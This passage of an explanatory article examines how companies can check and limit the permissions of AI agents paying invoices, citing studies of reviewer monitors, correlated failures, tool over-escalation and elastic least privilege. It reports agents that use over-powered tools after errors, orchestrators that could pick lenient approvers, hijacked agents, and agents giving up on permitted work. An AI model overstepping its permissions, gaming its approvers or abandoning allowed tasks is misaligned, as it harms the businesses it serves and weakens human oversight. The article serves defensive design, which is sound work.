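The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers also became less careful as they worked, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The two kinds of reviewer made largely unrelated mistakes. The table implies a correlation of only about 0.09, far lower than the correlation between most pairs of models. But the testers missed so many commands that requiring both kinds of reviewer to approve would have cut the number missed only from 116 to 110, so a second checker has to be attentive as well as independent.

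These testers may have been less careful than a company's own staff would be, because they knew they were in a study and were not working on their own projects. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. People seem to engage more with larger decisions. In Anthropic's data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, although they may reject many plans for reasons other than safety. The invoice company would probably get better judgement from its finance staff by asking them about a few unusual payments than about every transfer.

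The company can also learn from the design of auto mode, because Anthropic had to decide what its reviewer should see. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the other material because it might contain planted instructions. When Anthropic's engineers tried including both, the reviewer did worse on a test of actions that exceeded what the user wanted. When they left both out and also removed the user's messages, the reviewer missed fewer dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly requested.

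In the March tests, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up proposed code changes hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite their history. An employee who asks the orchestrator to pay this week's invoices hasn't agreed to a change in a supplier's bank details.

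This problem is worse in a hierarchy. Anthropic explains that a worker receives the orchestrator's instruction where a user's message would normally be, so whatever the orchestrator asks for looks authorised. Auto mode therefore also reviews the instruction when the orchestrator delegates the work, while the instruction can still be compared with what the user said. It reviews the worker's actions again at the end, but can then only attach a warning to the result.

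### Who should approve an invoice

The company doesn't need the same second key for every payment. It could divide them like this:

| Request | Second key |
|---|---|
| Payment below 10,000 euros that matches an open order and the account on file | Fixed rules, as in Jing's policy gate |
| Larger payment that matches | The same rules, then a finance employee who did not make the request |
| Payment that doesn't quite match, perhaps because of a partial delivery | A model reviewer that can refuse or refer it to a person |
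| New or changed bank details | A person who calls the supplier on a number the company already has |

The finance employee would then see only the larger payments and the doubtful ones.

The approver, whether a person or a model, should see the employee's original request and the payment's exact supplier, account, amount and order number. The approver should then get the order, the delivery record and the account on file directly from the company's systems. Accountants call comparing an order, a delivery record and an invoice a three-way match. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) argues that reviewers that read the same record can fail together, so a company with several reviewers should give them separate records.

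The orchestrator should not write the approver's briefing. If it writes that it has confirmed the supplier's new account, the approver starts with the orchestrator's conclusion, like a nurse who is told a colleague's answer before double-checking it. This is a problem even if the orchestrator is honest, because it may have misread an email, and a reviewer running on a similar model may find the same misreading convincing.

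The orchestrator should not choose the approver either. It could pick the most lenient one, or resubmit a refused request to a different approver. Software should assign approvers and count refusals across all of them. Auto mode, for example, counts refusals, and after three in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user to take over.

The orchestrator can still keep the power to put a payment on hold, because that power doesn't let it send money.

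### Whether a weak second check is still worthwhile

Supporters of agent checks can reply that checkers don't have to be fully independent to be useful. If each checker misses 10% of bad actions and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss only 6.4%, so the second catches more than a third of what the first missed. For payments that could cost the company thousands of euros, the second check may well be worth the price of another model call.

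This assumes that adding a second checker doesn't make either one less careful, but Sagan worried that people would shirk when they had backup. With a correlation of 0.6, the benefit disappears if each checker's miss rate rises from 10% to about 15%. If the checkers were independent, each could miss almost 32% before the pair did worse than one careful checker. The company can reduce this risk by not telling the orchestrator how the approver decides, and not telling the approver that anyone else has checked the payment.

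## What narrow permissions cost in finished work

A missing permission can leave work unfinished, whereas a second approval may delay a payment by a few minutes. Suppose the invoice company's agents are paying this week's invoices when the invoice reader opens an email from a supplier saying it has refunded 1,200 euros for damaged goods. The ledger agent can record the refund, but an agent should first confirm that the money has reached the company's bank account. No agent can do this because nobody expected a refund, so none was given permission to read the bank transactions.

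The system could refuse the step, as Jing's sandbox did with 11.1% of normal tasks. It could ask a person, although people accept nearly all such requests. Or an administrator could widen the agents' permissions so the problem doesn't recur, and after enough of these changes the agents would be able to do almost anything.

### Whether permissions can be known in advance

Sometimes the right permission depends on a fact that the agent discovers only during the task. For example, a ledger agent should record a refund only if the money has arrived. In *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), each test task has two versions with the same request, requester, tools and policies. The versions differ in a single fact in a company record, such as whether someone consented to the use of their data, and this fact determines whether the request is legitimate. Any permission fixed before the agent reads the record will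 therefore be wrong in one of the two versions.

Even a fully described task may not have a single smallest set of permissions. An agent might be able to confirm a refund by reading either the bank's transactions or the finance department's email, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) checked for this in the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. It found competing smallest sets for 3.2% of the Google tasks and about 30% to 33% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's online services. The competing sets always allowed different operations, so the paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

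Requests also leave out details. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a system that derives permissions from the wording of each task and asks the user about any call the wording doesn't cover. To avoid these interruptions, the agent can fill in missing details before it submits the task. For example, the orchestrator could read the supplier's email and then request permission to search the bank's records for 1,200 euros from that supplier. But an attacker might have written the email, so its details are safe to use for checking the bank's records and unsafe to use for changing the ledger.

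A written scope can settle many of the remaining cases. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) sets out eight general statements of what agents may do. Together with the users' requests, these statements gave the correct answer for all 389 combinations of a request and a target in its tests.

A company can also find unnecessary permissions by experiment. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a tool that removes a permission, runs a coding task again and checks whether the result still passes its tests. This works only if the tests cover everything the task legitimately requires. If the invoice company tested only ordinary invoices, permission to read bank transactions would look unnecessary, even though refunds require it.

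In practice, most permission grants are too wide. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one analysis in which cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had more permissions than they needed. In the paper's example, a coding assistant has to summarise the open issues in one GitHub project. It needs two read-only tools, but a common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every project the user can reach. A narrower token would be enough for this task, but not if the next task were to fix the project's code.

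### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

Supporters of broad permissions could reply that an orchestrator with many tools can still choose the least powerful one that works. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this. Each of its 544 simulated scenarios offers three ordinary tools and three with more power than the task needs, and any of the six can complete the task. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent can use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, bypassing the usual checks. The first call to each ordinary tool fails with a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

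Six of the eleven models used a stronger tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the ordinary ones. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

Most of this escalation followed an error. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, but did so in 13 after one ordinary tool failed and in 35 after two failed. An orchestrator with its own access to the bank might likewise use that access when the payment agent reports a temporary fault.

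Training one small model to refuse harmful requests cut its score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of unnecessarily strong tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at tool choice worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of unnecessarily strong tools to 27.0% with almost no loss on general tests.

These results are a good reason not to rely on an orchestrator's restraint. They don't show how much work would go unfinished without the stronger tools, because the ordinary tools were always sufficient in these scenarios, unlike in the refund case.

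### How elastic least privilege works

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a compromise called elastic least privilege, in which an agent can gain permissions during a task but has to pay for them from a budget. The planner sees the price of each option before choosing its next step. Software outside the model, called the issuer, sets the prices, grants the permissions and takes them back. It works within three limits:

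- The **baseline** is the set of permissions the agent always holds, at no cost.
- The **envelope** is the most the agent can obtain unless its owner changes the policy.
- The **ceiling** forbids certain combinations at any price.

Each extra permission has a power *w*, which might be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's access. The agent leases each permission for at most 60/*w* minutes, so a lease can last up to an hour for reading but 20 minutes for writing. The agent can return a permission early to save money.

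The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination. The main example is a rule, proposed by Meta, that no session may combine untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. If a fraction *φ* of the combination is already present, the issuer multiplies the price by

*s* = 1 / (1 − *φ*).

The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three is present and 3 when two are. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third. Giving back a permission doesn't reset the multiplier, because the agent may remember what it read. The total price per minute is

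*s* × Σ *h*ᵢ*w*ᵢ,

where *h*ᵢ is a surcharge that grows when the agent makes many requests in a short time.

In the paper's example, an agent that has read public comments has to repair a public project. Reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units per minute. Reading and writing together uses 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units per minute, because publishing code adds a way to send information out. An agent that reads for six minutes, writes for six and then gives both permissions back uses 93 units, including a small surcharge. If it had asked for both permissions at the start and kept them for 20 minutes, it would have used 240.

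The budget in this example holds 600 units and refills at 5 per minute. When it is empty, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline. Suppose the budget starts at *b*, refills at rate *r*, and receives extra credit *Δ* from the owner over *t* minutes. The power the agent holds above its baseline, added up over those minutes, can't exceed

*b* + *rt* + *Δ*.

An orchestrator that starts with a full budget and no extra credit can use at most 900 units in an hour, equivalent to holding 15 read permissions throughout. The limit applies even if an attacker controls the planner, as long as every route to the company's systems goes through the issuer. Workers share the orchestrator's budget and session history, so the orchestrator can't get a fresh allowance by creating another worker.

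The paper contains no experiments. Its figures come from a simulation with settings chosen to illustrate the idea, in which a hijacked agent gained access to eight private projects for 11 to 18 minutes each before its budget ran out. The ceiling stopped it from publishing them. The paper acknowledges that a time limit is weak protection against harm that takes seconds, so it recommends requiring separate approval for irreversible actions or forbidding them.

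The ceiling, like SEAgent's rule about outside sources, would block every payment at the invoice company, because paying an invoice combines untrusted input, sensitive ledger data and a transfer. Splitting these steps among three workers would not help. The company would need an approved exception for each payment, or a trusted component that passes on only checked information.

### Whether agents respond to visible privilege

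The proposal depends on planners taking the prices into account. In October 2026, an overlapping group of researchers tested a simpler version in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026), running the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", but set no budget, so the agents could ignore the labels without penalty. They also tried instructing the agents to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after a failure.

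The table shows the results for the five larger models. Each cell gives the rate with no help, with labels, and with both the labels and the instruction.

| Model | Used a stronger tool too early | Finished without a stronger tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38%, 19%, 3% | 19%, 22%, 51% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 19%, 6%, 1% | 4%, 6%, 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18%, 6%, 2% | 6%, 14%, 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6%, 2%, 0% | 51%, 52%, 66% |
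| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2%, 1%, 1% | 12%, 15%, 20% |

Labels alone reduced early escalation, but mostly by delaying it. Many agents tried each of the three ordinary tools once, got a temporary error each time, and then used a stronger tool, even though any of the ordinary tools would have worked on a second attempt. Adding the instruction led more agents to retry, so more of them finished safely.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. It completed only 20% of the scenarios without help, and 32% with the instruction alone. Some unfinished work that seems to result from narrow permissions may therefore result from agents giving up too soon. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect authorisation, similarly concludes that training needs to reduce failures on requests that agents are allowed to carry out. It also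 recommends that software enforce any refusal that a program can check.

The effect depended on the labels' content, since labels giving irrelevant response times did not reduce early escalation in any model. But in a smaller test on two models, most of the benefit remained when 30% of the costs were random. Agents will therefore follow some incorrect labels, and an attacker who could edit the labels might steer agents towards a dangerous tool. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues conclude that labels are a low-overhead addition to enforcement but can't replace it.

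### What central coordination contributes

The best evidence that an orchestrator helps get work done concerns coordination rather than permissions. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and design. In an independent team, the agents work separately and software joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results. The table shows how much better or worse these two kinds of team did than a single agent, as a percentage of the single agent's score.

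| Tasks | Single agent's score | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Office work | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Web research | 32% | −35% | 0% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |
| Repairing software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |

Financial analysis gained the most because agents could study a company's filings, news and operations at the same time. The Minecraft tasks had to be done in order, and teams wasted effort passing simple steps between agents. Paying an invoice is closer to the Minecraft tasks, since an agent must read the invoice before matching it and match it before paying it, although a company can process many invoices at once.

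The study's most widely quoted result is that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' text, of how much extra work coordination failures caused, not counts of wrong answers. Across all the tasks, single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time, centralised teams 46.3% and independent teams 37.0%. The error measure did not significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for the other differences between the teams.

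Teams with an orchestrator did better than teams with no coordination, but on average they did no better than a single agent and needed almost four times as many turns. Decentralised teams, whose agents debated, did slightly better than either, at 47.7%. The clearest pattern was that extra agents helped less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The tests used models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and stronger current models probably exceed that rate on more tasks.

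The mixed-model tests also complicate Dong and colleagues' earlier finding that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor. On web research, centralised teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than those with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. The workers in these tests had to do the searching themselves, whereas the executor in the earlier tests had to follow the planner's steps exactly.

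None of this tests whether an orchestrator should hold broad permissions. To isolate the effect of coordination, Kim, Gu and colleagues gave every design the same access to tools. An orchestrator with narrow permissions that reads its workers' reports and sends back bad results could provide the same benefit.

### What deployed systems allow

Research systems that manage cloud services usually limit a model's authority action by action. *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviews 39 studies of language models that help run computing services in data centres and on devices closer to users. The models usually interpret requests, suggest options or plan repairs, while other software checks and carries out the result. In one system, a model proposes schedules and an optimisation program chooses a feasible one. In another, software responds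 automatically to minor security threats but sends serious ones to experts.

The reviewers call authority in these systems "granular, not agent-wide". Even the agents with the most authority can use only certain tools on certain resources. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and test systems, and the studies of systems in real use mainly cover diagnosis and advice. Completing the permitted actions also doesn't always fix the problem. In one of the studies, the model's repair plans completed 71.9% of their tasks but restored the service only 25% of the time.

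Companies seem to be less careful than these researchers. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. The security company Illumio probably commissioned it, since one of its vice-presidents comments on the results. 70% said their organisations now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier, though this doesn't mean their agents generally act without approval. While 84% said they could see how AI reaches their data and systems, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes.

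Most respondents agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat, but only a quarter chose defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls. Illumio vice-president Raghu Nandakumara says companies don't want to disrupt a useful agent, so they plan to restrict it once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* reports that only 32% of organisations could detect and stop an unauthorised action automatically within minutes, and 46% couldn't easily reconstruct what an agent had done over the past 30 days.

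### The refund under each design

The table compares ways the invoice company could deal with the unexpected refund, assuming that a finance employee answers questions within an hour, that an administrator responds the next day, and that the broad orchestrator's bank credential happens to cover transactions as well as transfers.

| Design | How the system handles the refund | Delay | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
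| Broad orchestrator | Checks the bank and updates the ledger itself | Minutes | Permanent access to every transaction, including salaries, and to the whole ledger |
| Narrow orchestrator with workers equipped in advance | Asks the administrator to let a worker read transactions | A day | Small, if the administrator later removes the permission |
| Grant tied to the request | Asks the employee to extend the grant to this refund | An hour | One supplier and one amount |
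| Gateway | Refers the refund to a person because no rule covers it | An hour, then minutes once someone writes a rule | One type of checked request |
| Elastic least privilege | Leases permission to read transactions, then to update the ledger | Minutes, if the envelope and ceiling allow it | Up to 60 minutes of reading and 20 of writing |

The narrower designs only delay the refund. The company can still pay its invoices in the meantime, as long as the orchestrator sets the refund aside instead of stopping the whole run.

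A rough calculation shows when broad access would be worthwhile. Suppose one request in 50 needs an unexpected permission, and each delay costs 30 euros in staff time. Narrow permissions then cost 0.60 euros per request on average. If broad access could let a thief take 9,400 euros, it would save money only if it raised the chance of theft by less than about 1 in 16,000 per request. If each delay cost 3,000 euros, perhaps because it stopped a production line, the threshold would be about 1 in 160.

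The company can also make delays less common without letting the orchestrator send money. It could give the ledger agent a tool that checks with the bank whether a given supplier has paid in a given amount and returns only yes or no. The system could then record most refunds within minutes, and no agent would see the salaries.
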